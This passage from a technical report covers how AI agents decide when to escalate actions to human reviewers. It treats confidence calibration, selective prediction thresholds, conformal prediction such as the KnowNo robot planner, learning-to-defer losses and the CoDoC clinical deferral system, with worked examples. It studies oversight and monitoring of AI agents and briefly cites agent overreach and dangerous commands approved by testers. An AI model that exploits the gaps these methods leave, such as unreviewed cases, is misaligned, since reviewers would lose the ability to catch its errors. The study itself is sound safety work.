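Choosing better tasks to hand over explains only part of the gain over random handover. Opus 5 also planned each task and checked progress. After a handover, the small model kept scoring the situation every three steps, and Opus 5 had to reconsider its next action if the score was high. Without this monitoring, the Qwen3.5 version solved 68% of the tasks, so nearly half of its 12-point lead over random handover seems to come from it.

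The signal was modest. For judging steps, its AUROC was 0.61 for Nemotron-3 and 0.58 for Qwen3.8, compared with 0.49 and 0.54 for the best measure based on token probabilities. For judging tasks before they started, its AUROC was 0.75 for Nemotron-3 and 0.60 for Qwen3.8, compared with 0.58 and 0.67 for token probabilities. Wang and colleagues also tested a detector of stalled progress with EvoCUA-8B. It handed over 50% of the tasks and reached 58% success, slightly below the success rate from handing over 45% of tasks at random, although the detector cost less to run.

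A weak ranking can still be useful here because the helper is a much better model that answers at once. Handing half of the tasks to a person would cost far more, and a budget set on old tasks doesn't guarantee the workload on new ones. Qwen3.5 escalated 64% of tasks against a target of 50%, which would give human reviewers over a quarter more cases than planned.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that handing over will help, because the task may be just as hard for the helper, as Punzi and colleagues warned. After handover, the monitoring raised an alarm on 31 of the Qwen3.5 tasks. Opus 5 working alone solved 52% of those, compared with 75% of the other tasks handed over.

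## Calibrating the estimate and limiting errors in unreviewed work

A team can correct a badly calibrated estimate using past actions whose outcomes it knows. It groups the actions by the agent's stated confidence and counts how many in each group were right.

| Stated confidence | Actions | Right | Actual success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 9 points |
| 90% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 15 points |
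| 80% | 200 | 136 | 68% | 12 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the actions. Here it is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 12 = 11.4 points, or 0.114.

Real agents state many confidence values, so the team has to group them into bands, and its choice of bands can hide errors. Suppose an agent states 70% for 100 actions and gets 90 right, then states 90% for another 100 and gets 70 right. With a separate band for each value, the calibration error is 20 points. With one band covering both, average confidence and average success are both 80%, so the error is zero. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bands can change which of two methods looks better.

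Estimates from small bands are also noisy. If the true success rate is 90%, the rate measured over 100 actions will usually fall between 84% and 96%. Lin and colleagues found that pooling estimates from all stages of a run hid overconfidence that appeared only late, so a team should measure early and late steps separately.

### Four ways to correct the numbers

The most direct correction replaces each stated confidence with the success rate of its band, so 99% in a band with a 90% success rate becomes 90%. Temperature scaling instead adjusts every estimate with a single number, *T*. It converts the confidence *c* to log-odds, *z* = ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), divides by *T*, and converts the result back to a probability. A *T* above 1 pulls every estimate towards 50%.

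Setting *T* = 2 takes the square root of the odds. Odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1, so 99% becomes 91%. Similarly, 90% becomes 75% and 80% becomes 67%. The calibration error on the 1,000 actions falls from 0.114 to about 0.007, but the team chose *T* to fit these actions, so it should confirm the improvement on others.

As with signal B in the previous section, the correction also makes an agent that never asked for review start asking. If one error is as bad as 5 reviews and the reviewer catches every error, this cuts the total burden of errors and reviews on these actions from the equivalent of 945 reviews to 750.

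Temperature scaling divides the log-odds *z* of an agent's stated confidence by a positive constant *T*, so it can't move a stated 80% below 50%. It therefore can't correct an agent that usually fails when it claims to be 80% sure, as the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested did. Platt scaling can, because it replaces *z*/*T* with *a* × *z* + *b*. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1.1, a stated 80% becomes 40%.

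Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as stated confidence increases. It can correct almost any pattern of miscalibration, but it needs more data to avoid fitting noise.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared such methods on image and document classifiers. One network that sorted images into 100 categories had a calibration error of 16.5% before correction. Temperature scaling cut it to 1.3%, the band method to 2.7% and isotonic regression to 5.0%. A more flexible method with thousands of parameters raised it to 25.5%, because it fitted the quirks of the labelled cases. These classifiers are old. But the researchers had thousands of labelled images, so a team with a few hundred labelled agent runs has even more reason to start with a method that has only one or two parameters.

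### Choosing a threshold for a target error rate

A team that sets a maximum error rate for unreviewed work, as Lonkar suggests, needs a threshold that meets it. Researchers in selective prediction describe this choice with two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases the model handles alone, which is 1 − *e* when every other case goes to a reviewer. Selective risk is the error rate within that share.

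In the example, an agent that never asks has a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 18.9%. If it asks about the actions it rates at 80%, coverage drops to 80% and selective risk to 15.6%. If it acts alone only on those it rates at 99%, coverage is 50% and selective risk is 10%. Plotting these points gives a risk-coverage curve. If the ratings didn't distinguish good actions from bad, the curve would stay flat at 18.9%. No threshold can bring this agent's selective risk below 10%, because its 500 highest-rated actions all have the same rating.

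Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a method for choosing the threshold with a guaranteed error rate:

1. Collect labelled cases that played no part in training the model, and sort them by confidence.
2. Set a trial threshold in the middle of the list, and count the errors *x* among the *n* cases at or above it.
3. Compute an upper limit, *b*, on the true error rate. This is the rate at which *x* or fewer errors in *n* cases would have a probability of only δ/*k*. Here δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and *k* is the number of thresholds the search will try.
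4. If *b* is below the target, lower the threshold so that the model answers more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat until the search has tried *k* thresholds.

In symbols, *b* solves Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *j*) = δ/*k*, where the sum runs from *j* = 0 to *x*. Dividing δ by *k* allows for the chance that one of several thresholds looks good by luck. Each trial halves the remaining list, so 5,000 cases need 13 trials. The method always returns a threshold, even when none meets the target, so the team has to check the final *b*.

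The researchers tested the method on a classifier that sorted images into ten categories and was wrong 6.5% of the time. They chose the thresholds on about 5,000 images and measured the results on another 5,000.

| Target error rate | Images the classifier answered | Error rate on those images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

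At the 1% target, a reviewer would receive about 21 of every 100 images, and those 21 would include nearly 90% of the errors. Few agents' confidence estimates separate errors from correct work nearly that well.

Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ at 0.1%, but their published error limits look too low for that setting. At the 1% target, the classifier made about 31 errors on the 3,911 images it answered in the data used to choose the threshold. For those counts, their formula gives a limit of about 1.5%, not the reported 0.99%. This doesn't affect the measured error rates, but a team that copies the method should recompute the limits.

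The search also makes rare errors harder to rule out. Limiting the estimated error rate to one in a thousand takes roughly 3,000 error-free checks without a search, and about 5,600 with a search over 13 thresholds.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about a set of possible answers rather than a single one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the basic version. The user chooses an acceptable miss rate, α, and collects *n* past cases with known right answers. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. The cutoff, *q̂*, is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th lowest score (the brackets mean rounding up). For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer the model gives a probability of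 at least 1 − *q̂*.

The set then includes the right answer at least 1 − α of the time, because if the new case resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the *n* + 1 positions in the order. This holds however bad the model's probabilities are, though bad ones produce larger sets.

Suppose a team has 19 past cases and accepts a miss rate of 10%. The cutoff is the 18th lowest score, because ⌈(19 + 1) × 0.9⌉ = 18. If that score is 0.72, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 28%. If the coding agent is told to "tidy up afterwards", it might assign 55% to deleting only its own temporary files, 35% to deleting old branches as well, and 10% to something else. Two options pass, so it asks. If the probabilities were 80%, 15% and 5%, only the first option would pass, and the agent would go ahead.

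The number of labelled cases limits the guarantee. With 19 cases and a target miss rate of 1%, the threshold would be the 20th lowest of 19 scores, which doesn't exist, so every option stays in the set and the agent always asks. A 1% miss rate needs at least 99 cases, and a 0.1% rate needs 999. Even with enough cases, the true rate depends on which ones the team collected. For a 90% target, Angelopoulos and Bates show that 1,000 cases usually give a true rate between 88% and 92%. Their formula gives about 84% to 95% for 100 cases.

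The guarantee also applies to the miss rate across all cases, including those where the agent asks. If the agent acts alone in a third of cases and every miss is among them, a 10% overall miss rate means that 30% of its unreviewed actions are wrong. Teams that care about these errors should therefore also measure selective risk, the error rate among cases where the agent acts alone.

### KnowNo, a robot planner that asks for help

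*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. Its system, KnowNo, has a language model propose four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question over these options, and KnowNo uses the probability of each letter as its confidence in that option. If the prediction set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, KnowNo shows the options in the set to a person, who picks one or stops the robot.

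For example, someone might ask a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are both on the counter. If both options stay in the set, the robot asks which bowl the person means.

The researchers calibrated KnowNo on 400 labelled scenarios and compared it with a method that adds options, from most to least likely, until their total probability passes a limit. They tuned that method to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation.

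| Task | Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Adding up probabilities | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Adding up probabilities | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for planning with 14 percentage points fewer questions than the alternative. But in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of step and not whether the arm carries it out. Even with fewer questions, a person could rarely have left the robot alone in the food task, because it asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

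KnowNo asks for help more often when its underlying model is worse. With GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters regardless of the question, it still reached its planning target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the robot asks for help in 67% of cases and the person answers one in ten of those questions incorrectly, the 85% guarantee falls to about 78%.

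### From lists of options to agents' actions

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and Bates also describe, doesn't need a short list of options, so it can be used for a coding agent that could write almost any command next. The team defines a loss that never rises as the agent asks more often, such as 1 for each wrong action that runs without review and 0 otherwise. It then chooses the least cautious setting whose average loss on *n* past cases is at most α − (*B* − α)/*n*, where α is the target and *B* is the largest possible loss. With 1,000 cases, α = 10% and *B* = 1, the average loss can be at most 9.91%.

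Several projects have since applied conformal methods to language-model agents. *CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control for agents that operate phone apps, aiming to keep the rate of harmful actions among those the agent carries out within a limit the user sets. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) combines conformal prediction with training that minimizes running costs at a reliability level the user chooses. In *CommCP* (2026), robots that explore a space together use conformal prediction to calibrate the messages they send each other.

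*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) chooses its threshold during the work. It withholds every output at first, collects evidence on a range of thresholds, and releases outputs only under a threshold certified using that evidence. An automatic verifier checks every output, including withheld ones, so the method suits work that software can check. Without such a verifier, a person would have to check every action, as under the approval gate the team wanted to replace.

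### What the guarantees leave out

An average can hide a complete failure on one kind of action. Suppose 90% of an agent's actions are edits and 10% are deletions. A prediction set that always contains the right choice for edits and never for deletions still meets a 90% target. Angelopoulos and Bates describe calibrating each group separately to fix this. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) likewise splits risk control for agents' tool calls by role.

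Calibrating separately for each kind of action requires enough cases of each. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates, a team has to log about 12,500 actions to collect 100 irreversible ones. Even then, the guarantee can't hold for every individual case.

The same technique can set a floor for the flagged share, *r*, if the team calibrates only on actions it knows were harmful. Suppose it has 52, the number in Anthropic's set of real overreach. To flag at least 90% of future harmful actions on average, the rule has to flag ⌈53 × 0.9⌉ = 48 of the 52. The highest floor that 52 cases can support is 52/53, or about 98%. The floor holds only if future harm resembles the harm in the set, which is doubtful when the set contains only harm that somebody noticed.

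All these methods assume that future cases resemble past ones. Suppose an agent gets 2% of edits and 20% of database changes wrong. If database changes make up a tenth of its work, its overall error rate is 3.8%, but if they grow to half, it is 11%. A team that knows the new mix can give past database changes more weight when it calibrates, as long as the agent's error rate on each kind of work stays the same. If the change is gradual and the team doesn't know its shape, it can give recent cases more weight, but then it relies on fewer cases. Calibration may not hold when the work changes, either. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites evidence that both accuracy and calibration get worse when the data shift.

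Rare, severe harm is the hardest case. Suppose a team counts an ordinary error as a loss of 1 and a deleted customer database as a loss of 1,000, and wants the average loss per action to be at most 0.1. The limit in the risk control formula is then 0.1 − 999.9/*n*, which is negative when *n*, the number of labelled cases, is below 9,999. No threshold then qualifies, even if the agent has never deleted a database, and the agent has to ask for approval of every action. A rule that always requires approval for deletions takes much less work than collecting 10,000 labelled cases.

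### From one step to a whole run

A long run can be likely to contain an error even when each step is almost certainly right. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the steps are independent, a run of 50 steps has a 0.99^50, or about 61%, chance of being entirely right. By 69 steps, the chance is below half. For a 50-step run to have a 90% chance, each step would need about a 99.8% chance of being right.

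Small gains in accuracy allow much longer runs. Following the reasoning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), an agent with accuracy *p* per step can take ln *s*/ln *p* steps before its chance of a perfect run falls to *s*. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps before that chance falls to 50% from 69 to 693. The paper also notes that real models' accuracy changes during a run and that they sometimes correct their mistakes.

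Dependence between steps can change the result greatly, as in Lin and colleagues' two-step example. If each of 50 steps is right 99% of the time, the share of runs that are entirely right can be anywhere from 50% to 99%. The exact calculation multiplies each step's chance of being right given that all earlier steps were right, but few teams have enough labelled runs to estimate those chances.

Measurements differ on whether real agents do better or worse than the simple formula predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of workflow segments when it did them one at a time. If errors were independent, it would have completed about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which doesn't recheck every intermediate result in a chain.

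*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that most of the ten models it tested, over 23,392 attempts, did worse on long tasks than they would if errors were independent. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33% on tasks about four times as long, but it managed 22.2%. The paper suggests that errors are positively correlated, because an agent that goes wrong tends to stay wrong. This can't fully explain the shortfall, because positive correlation would make entirely correct runs more common if accuracy at each step stayed the same. The long tasks were probably also harder step by step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats the independence formula as a useful baseline and says that long runs tend either to go fine or to go badly off course.

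The risk of failure also depends on how often an agent repairs its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a run in which each step may introduce an error, repair an earlier one, or turn an earlier one into a failure. If an unrepaired error has a 5% chance per step of causing failure and a 5% chance of being repaired, the agent repairs half of its errors before they cause failure. If the chance of repair is 45%, it repairs nine in ten. Asking a person a question partway through a run can also create a chance to repair an error.

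Suppose 40 of the 50 steps are right 99.9% of the time and the other 10 are right 95.4% of the time. Average accuracy is still about 99%, and about 60% of runs are entirely right if errors are independent. If the agent escalates those 10 steps and the reviewer catches and fixes every error, 96% of runs are right. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, 80% of runs are right. If the agent picks 10 steps at random instead, only about 67% of runs are right, even with a perfect reviewer.

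KnowNo handles dependent steps by calibrating on whole runs. It scores each past run by its worst step, the one where the model gave the right option the lowest probability. A cutoff based on those scores keeps the right option in the set at every step in the chosen share of runs, however the steps depend on each other. The robot asks more questions as a result, because the worst of many steps is usually worse than a typical one. Someone also has to label the right choice at every step, which took Ren and colleagues about 4 hours for 400 scenarios, compared with 1.5 hours for single steps. Their food-sorting runs involved only three items, whereas labelling 400 coding runs of 50 steps each would mean judging 20,000 actions.

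## Learning from reviewers' records which cases to defer

A confidence threshold uses only the agent's chance of being right. Learning to defer also estimates the reviewer's chance of being right, from records of what reviewers decided and how those decisions turned out.

Suppose a coding agent takes 100 steps of each of four kinds, and the team knows how often the agent and the developer who reviews its work get each kind right. The last two columns show who decides under an 80% threshold and under a learned rule.

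| Kind of step | Agent right | Reviewer right | 80% threshold | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 98% | 95% | Agent | Agent |
| Deleting old branches | 60% | 90% | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Changing the database's structure | 85% | 96% | Agent | Reviewer |
| Fixing a fault that appears at random | 55% | 50% | Reviewer | Agent |

Both rules send 200 of the 400 steps to the reviewer. The threshold gets 323 steps right and the learned rule gets 339. An approval gate on every step would get 331 right, so the threshold does worse than the gate, while the learned rule does better with half the reviews. Random faults are hard for both the agent and the reviewer, so sending them to her uses 100 reviews and makes the result slightly worse. Leaving them to the agent isn't safe either, and the team may prefer that it doesn't attempt them.

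Because reviews also take time, the rule should send a case to the reviewer only if the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the agent's by more than c_l/c_w, where c_l is the loss from a review and c_w is the loss from an error. For database changes the gap is 11 points, so a review is worthwhile if an error is at least about 9 times as bad as a review. If the reviewer is always right, this is Chow's rule.

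### Adding "ask" to the list of answers

A team could estimate the two chances separately and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a single model to do both jobs. Each training record holds a case *x*, the right answer *y* and the reviewer's answer *m*. The model consists of a classifier *f*, which picks an answer, and a deferral rule *d*, which is 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 if it doesn't. The system loss is the error rate of the model and the reviewer together:

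L(*f*, *d*) = E[ 1{*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*} × 1{*d*(*x*) = 0} + 1{*m* ≠ *y*} × 1{*d*(*x*) = 1} ]

Here E means the average over cases, and 1{…} is 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. A case counts as an error only if whoever decides it is wrong. The loss is lowest when the classifier picks the most likely answer and the rule defers whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the classifier to be right.

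Training can't easily minimize this loss directly. A small change to the model usually leaves the number of errors the same, which gives no hint about which way to adjust it. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the real one. The model gives a score *g* to each possible answer and one more score to "ask", as if asking were another answer. The surrogate loss for one case is

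−log( exp(*g*_y) / *S* ) − 1{*m* = *y*} × log( exp(*g*_ask) / *S* ),

where *S* is the sum of exp(*g*) over all the answers and "ask". Each fraction is an option's share, and the shares add up to 1. In use, the model takes the option with the highest score.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 50% to keeping a branch, 20% to deleting it and 30% to asking, and keeping it is right. If the reviewer got this case wrong, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and training lowers the probability of asking. If she got it right, the second term adds −ln 0.3, or 1.20, and training raises that probability.

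Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate is consistent, meaning that a model that minimizes it perfectly also makes the fewest possible errors. At the minimum, each answer's share is its probability of being right divided by 1 + *q*, where *q* is the reviewer's chance of being right, and the share for "ask" is *q*/(1 + *q*). Since every share has the same divisor, the option most likely to be right still has the largest share. If keeping the branch has a 60% chance of being right, deleting it has a 40% chance, and the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the shares are 32%, 21% and 47%, so the model asks. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern.

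When some errors are worse than others, a more general version weights each option by how much less bad it is than the worst option. If wrongly deleting a branch is as bad as 1,000 reviews, the weights are 1,000 for keeping it, 999 for asking and 0 for deleting it. Keeping the branch and asking then get almost equal weight in training, which is sensible when either one avoids the wrong deletion.

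Training one model instead of two helps most when data are scarce. In a test with a simulated expert and 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, the joint method got 70% right, while training separate models and comparing their confidence got 62%. With the full training set, the advantage averaged about one percentage point.

The basic loss also doesn't account for the reviewer's time. In a test with labels from real crowd workers, the joint method got 96.3% of images right and sent 48% to the simulated person, while comparing confidence got 95.1% right and sent 21%. The joint method used about 23 extra reviews for each extra error it prevented, so it is the better choice only if preventing an error is worth more than that many reviews. Mozannar and Sontag's framework can include a penalty for each review.

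### Two repairs to the loss

A team that wants to weigh review costs needs the reviewer's chance of being right, and the surrogate estimates it poorly. The share for "ask" should be *q*/(1 + *q*), so the estimate of *q* is that share divided by one minus itself. A share of 60% therefore implies that the reviewer is right 150% of the time. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) reports that 39.4% of the estimates on CIFAR-10 were above 100%, and that capping them at 100% still left a calibration error of 7.6%.

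Verma and Nalisnick replace the shared total with separate yes-or-no (one-vs-all) questions, one for each answer and one for whether the reviewer will be right. The estimated probability that the reviewer is right becomes 1/(1 + exp(−*g*_ask)), which is always between 0 and 1, and the calibration error falls to 3.0%. Their loss is also consistent, and they report accuracy that matches or beats the original's. They warn that one-vs-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or one answer is much more common than the others. Both conditions are likely in agent logs.

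The other fix is for models that can't fit every pattern. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed a simple problem where a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule together make no errors, yet every earlier method they tried failed to find a good pair. They proved that even doing clearly better than random guessing is computationally intractable in general, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Their exact solver handles only moderately sized problems. For larger ones, they propose a new surrogate loss that is realizable-consistent, meaning that if some pair in the chosen family of models makes no errors, minimizing the loss finds it.

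That property isn't enough by itself. Mozannar and Sontag's extension of the loss from Madras and colleagues has it, but in their CIFAR-10 test, training with this loss produced a model that never deferred.

### Several reviewers with limited time

When several reviewers are available, the rule also has to choose among them. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) define each reviewer's cost on a case as the loss from their answer plus a fee for consulting them, and the rule picks the reviewer with the lowest expected cost. They then extend the rule to also choose what information to buy for that reviewer, such as a document or a tool's output.

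The choice of which information to gather can change who should decide. Suppose wrongly deleting a branch is as bad as spending the time of 20 reviews, interrupting the colleague who created the branch takes as long as 4 reviews, and fetching and reading its history takes half as long as one review.

| Who decides | Extra information | Chance of error | Expected cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
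| Developer | None | 30% | 7.0 |
| Developer | Branch history | 5% | 2.5 |
| Colleague | None | 2% | 4.4 |
| Colleague | Branch history | 2% | 4.9 |

Without the history, the agent should ask the colleague. If it can supply the history, it should ask the developer.

Multiplying a loss for choosing the reviewer by a loss for choosing the information can lead to the wrong choice. In Montreuil and colleagues' example, one expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while another has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice, but minimizing the combined loss selects the second because the combined loss also counts the 0.90 option, which nobody would use. Their method had the lowest average loss at every fee they tested on two datasets, but those results come from development data that they also used to choose one of the method's settings.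 The method also needs every expert's unaided answer on every training record, which is easy to get from models but expensive to get from people.

Reviewers also have limited time. The method of Mozannar, Lang and colleagues can cap the share of cases that go to people, but a single cap doesn't stop the best reviewer from getting all of them. Suppose a senior reviewer has a 95% chance of being right on one case and 90% on another, a junior reviewer has a 90% chance on the first and 60% on the second, and each has time for one case. The senior reviewer is better at both, but she should take the second, where the junior reviewer is much weaker. In 2024, Alves and colleagues developed a method that assigns cases under a separate limit for each reviewer, using past data to estimate each reviewer's errors.

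Limits like these assume a fixed amount of reviewer time. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, instead model the queue and add a penalty for every case that waits in it. The best rule is still to defer a case when the AI model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold, but each deferral also delays later cases, so the threshold falls as the queue grows. Their experiments penalize a review a quarter as much as an error, which would give a threshold of 75% if reviews were immediate. Because their reviewer is slow, the threshold is at most about 69%, even when the queue is empty.

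### CoDoC, a rule learned from clinicians' decisions

Most teams can't retrain the model behind their agent, so they can't train it together with a deferral rule. Hospitals have the same problem with diagnostic software, which regulation may prevent them from changing. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes a solution called CoDoC, developed mainly at Google and DeepMind.

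CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and adds a small rule that uses only the AI's confidence score. For each past case, the hospital needs the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis, such as a biopsy result. CoDoC estimates whether the clinicians or the AI do better at each score, given an adjustable trade-off between missed disease and false alarms. It defers to the clinicians at the scores where they do better. Because cancers are rare in screening, it smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores so that a few unusual cases don't determine the result.

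The largest test used the mammograms of 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. The table gives sensitivity (the share of disease found) followed by specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared).

| Test | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, UK, two readers and an arbiter | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
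| Breast screening, US, one reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, Bangladesh, one of five AI products | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |

In the UK test, CoDoC cut the number of readings from 2.1 per case to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 21%. In the US test, CoDoC cut readings by 53%, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers, of which the AI found 26 (a sensitivity of 86.7%) and CoDoC found 29.

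CoDoC improved on three of the five tuberculosis products. For the other two, the researchers checked whether any deferral rule based on the confidence score could have helped. They let the rule defer in up to ten separate score ranges and fitted it directly to the test cases, which would normally make a method look better than it is. It still barely beat the AI alone. A team can run the same check on its agent's records before building anything, and drop the idea if even a rule fitted directly to those records doesn't help.

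All these results are retrospective. Clinicians had read the scans in ordinary practice or for an earlier study, and a radiologist who receives only the cases the AI defers may read them differently. Dvijotham and colleagues say that prospective studies are needed to confirm the benefit. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports a similar system for liver scarring that cut the need for radiologists' assessments by 74 to 92%. The model was better than the radiologists at diagnosing early scarring but worse at diagnosing cirrhosis.

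### What an agent's records leave out

CoDoC had a true diagnosis for each case, but an approval log usually records only the agent's action and the reviewer's decision, not whether the decision was right. If a team treats the decision as the truth, the reviewer is never wrong, and the rule defers whenever the model has any doubt. A rule trained this way on the log of Anthropic's testers would count 910 approvals of dangerous commands as correct. In Mozannar, Lang and colleagues' X-ray example, the true answer could come from three or more radiologists other than the one whose decisions the rule learns from. For an agent, it could come from later test failures, undone changes, or a second person who checks a sample.

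Records of reviewers' decisions build up slowly. To reliably tell a reviewer who is right 90% of the time from an agent that is right 80% of the time, a team needs about 200 cases of a given kind with known outcomes. If those cases are irreversible actions, collecting 200 would take about 25,000 actions, based on Anthropic's estimate of how rare irreversible actions are. Mozannar and Sontag reduced the number of reviewer answers needed by training a model on 5,000 reviewed images to predict the person's errors and using its predictions for the remaining images. They still needed the right answer for every image.

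Reviewers also change, though most of these methods treat them as fixed. Anthropic's testers became less vigilant as a session went on, so a rule that uses their average catch rate underestimates them early and overestimates them late. The team could add the number of prompts the reviewer has already seen as an input to the rule. More encouragingly, CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every UK reader whose decisions it hadn't learned from, though these were trained professionals doing one well-defined task. Montreuil's thesis summary lists adapting to changing experts as ongoing work, and the cases can change too.

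Many benchmarks avoid these problems by simulating the expert. Saketos and colleagues assume an expert who is never wrong. Mozannar and Sontag's simulated expert for CIFAR-10 is perfect on some categories of image and guesses on the others. Verma and Nalisnick's is right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the other five. Such large differences between categories are easy to learn. When Mozannar and Sontag used real people's labels, average accuracy was 91.0% for cats and 97.8% for horses, a much smaller difference for a deferral rule to use.

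The original loss also needs a fixed list of answers, but agents take actions. A team can get around this by having the model decide only whether to allow or block a proposed command, with "ask" as a third option. That works for a single command, but not for a plan in which an early choice changes every later one. The records also lack outcomes for refused actions, because nobody finds out what those actions would have done.

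The hardest gap to fill in reviewers' records is the cases no one reviewed. Once a team replaces its approval gate with selective escalation, it gets feedback only on the escalated actions. Suppose an agent is right half the time on some kind of action and the first three reviews find no error, which has a one in eight chance of happening. A rule that uses only the average of past reviews would estimate the agent's accuracy at 100%, stop escalating those actions, and never get the feedback that would correct the estimate.

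Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far. With 100,000 cases to handle, three correct decisions out of three give a lower limit of about 1%, so the rule keeps sending cases to reviewers to find out where the agent is reliable. The agent would have to be right in 39 reviewed cases in a row to raise the limit above 69%.

A team can also review a random sample of the actions it doesn't escalate. If it reviews 2% of 9,500 such actions, it checks 190, and each represents 50. Finding three errors would suggest about 150 among all 9,500, although the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 430.

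Every action that reaches the old gate gets a human decision, so a team should collect those records before it removes the gate. Logs from another model may not be a good substitute. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that the confidence levels at which GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini escalate differ by 38 percentage points, so their logs would cover quite different cases.

### When a plain threshold does as well

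If the reviewer is equally accurate on every kind of case, learning where she errs does not improve the rule. The rule then reduces to Lonkar's threshold, which is her accuracy minus c_l/c_w.

A threshold also does well when the agent's confidence is informative. Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by how many of 20 sampled answers agreed. On two sets of maths problems, a rule that treated this share as the probability of a correct answer, and allowed for the queue, generally did about as well as their learning method. On medical exam questions, the share was almost unrelated to accuracy unless all 20 answers agreed, and the rule's extra loss, compared with a rule given the true accuracies, was 20 to 65 times that of their best learning method.

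With enough data, simpler methods do about as well. Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with a search for the best score thresholds, again using clinicians' past decisions, and the two gave nearly identical results on the large UK and tuberculosis datasets. CoDoC was better only on the small US dataset. In Mozannar and Sontag's test on offensive tweets, a method that compared separate estimates for the model and the expert was 92.4% accurate, compared with 92.9% for joint training.

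Most teams with agents have few labelled reviews and can't retrain the model, so they can start by filling in a table like the one for the four kinds of step and setting a confidence threshold for each row. If an error is as bad as 20 reviews, the thresholds are 90% for routine edits, 85% for branch deletions, 91% for database changes and 45% for random faults. An agent whose confidence matches its accuracy on each kind of step would make the same choices as the learned rule, without any training. A trained rule is worth the extra work only if the reviewer's accuracy varies a lot within a row and the team has enough checked cases to show it.

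## Prompting and training agents to ask

A table of thresholds works only if software outside the model applies it. In many agents, the model decides when to stop and ask, so a team needs to know how readily its model asks and whether prompting or further training can change that.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models predicted what people had decided in five kinds of case: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether raters called a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a viewer rated higher, and which group a driverless car should save in a crash. The paper reports the crash dilemmas separately because agents rarely face them. Models escalated between 68% and 100% of these dilemmas.

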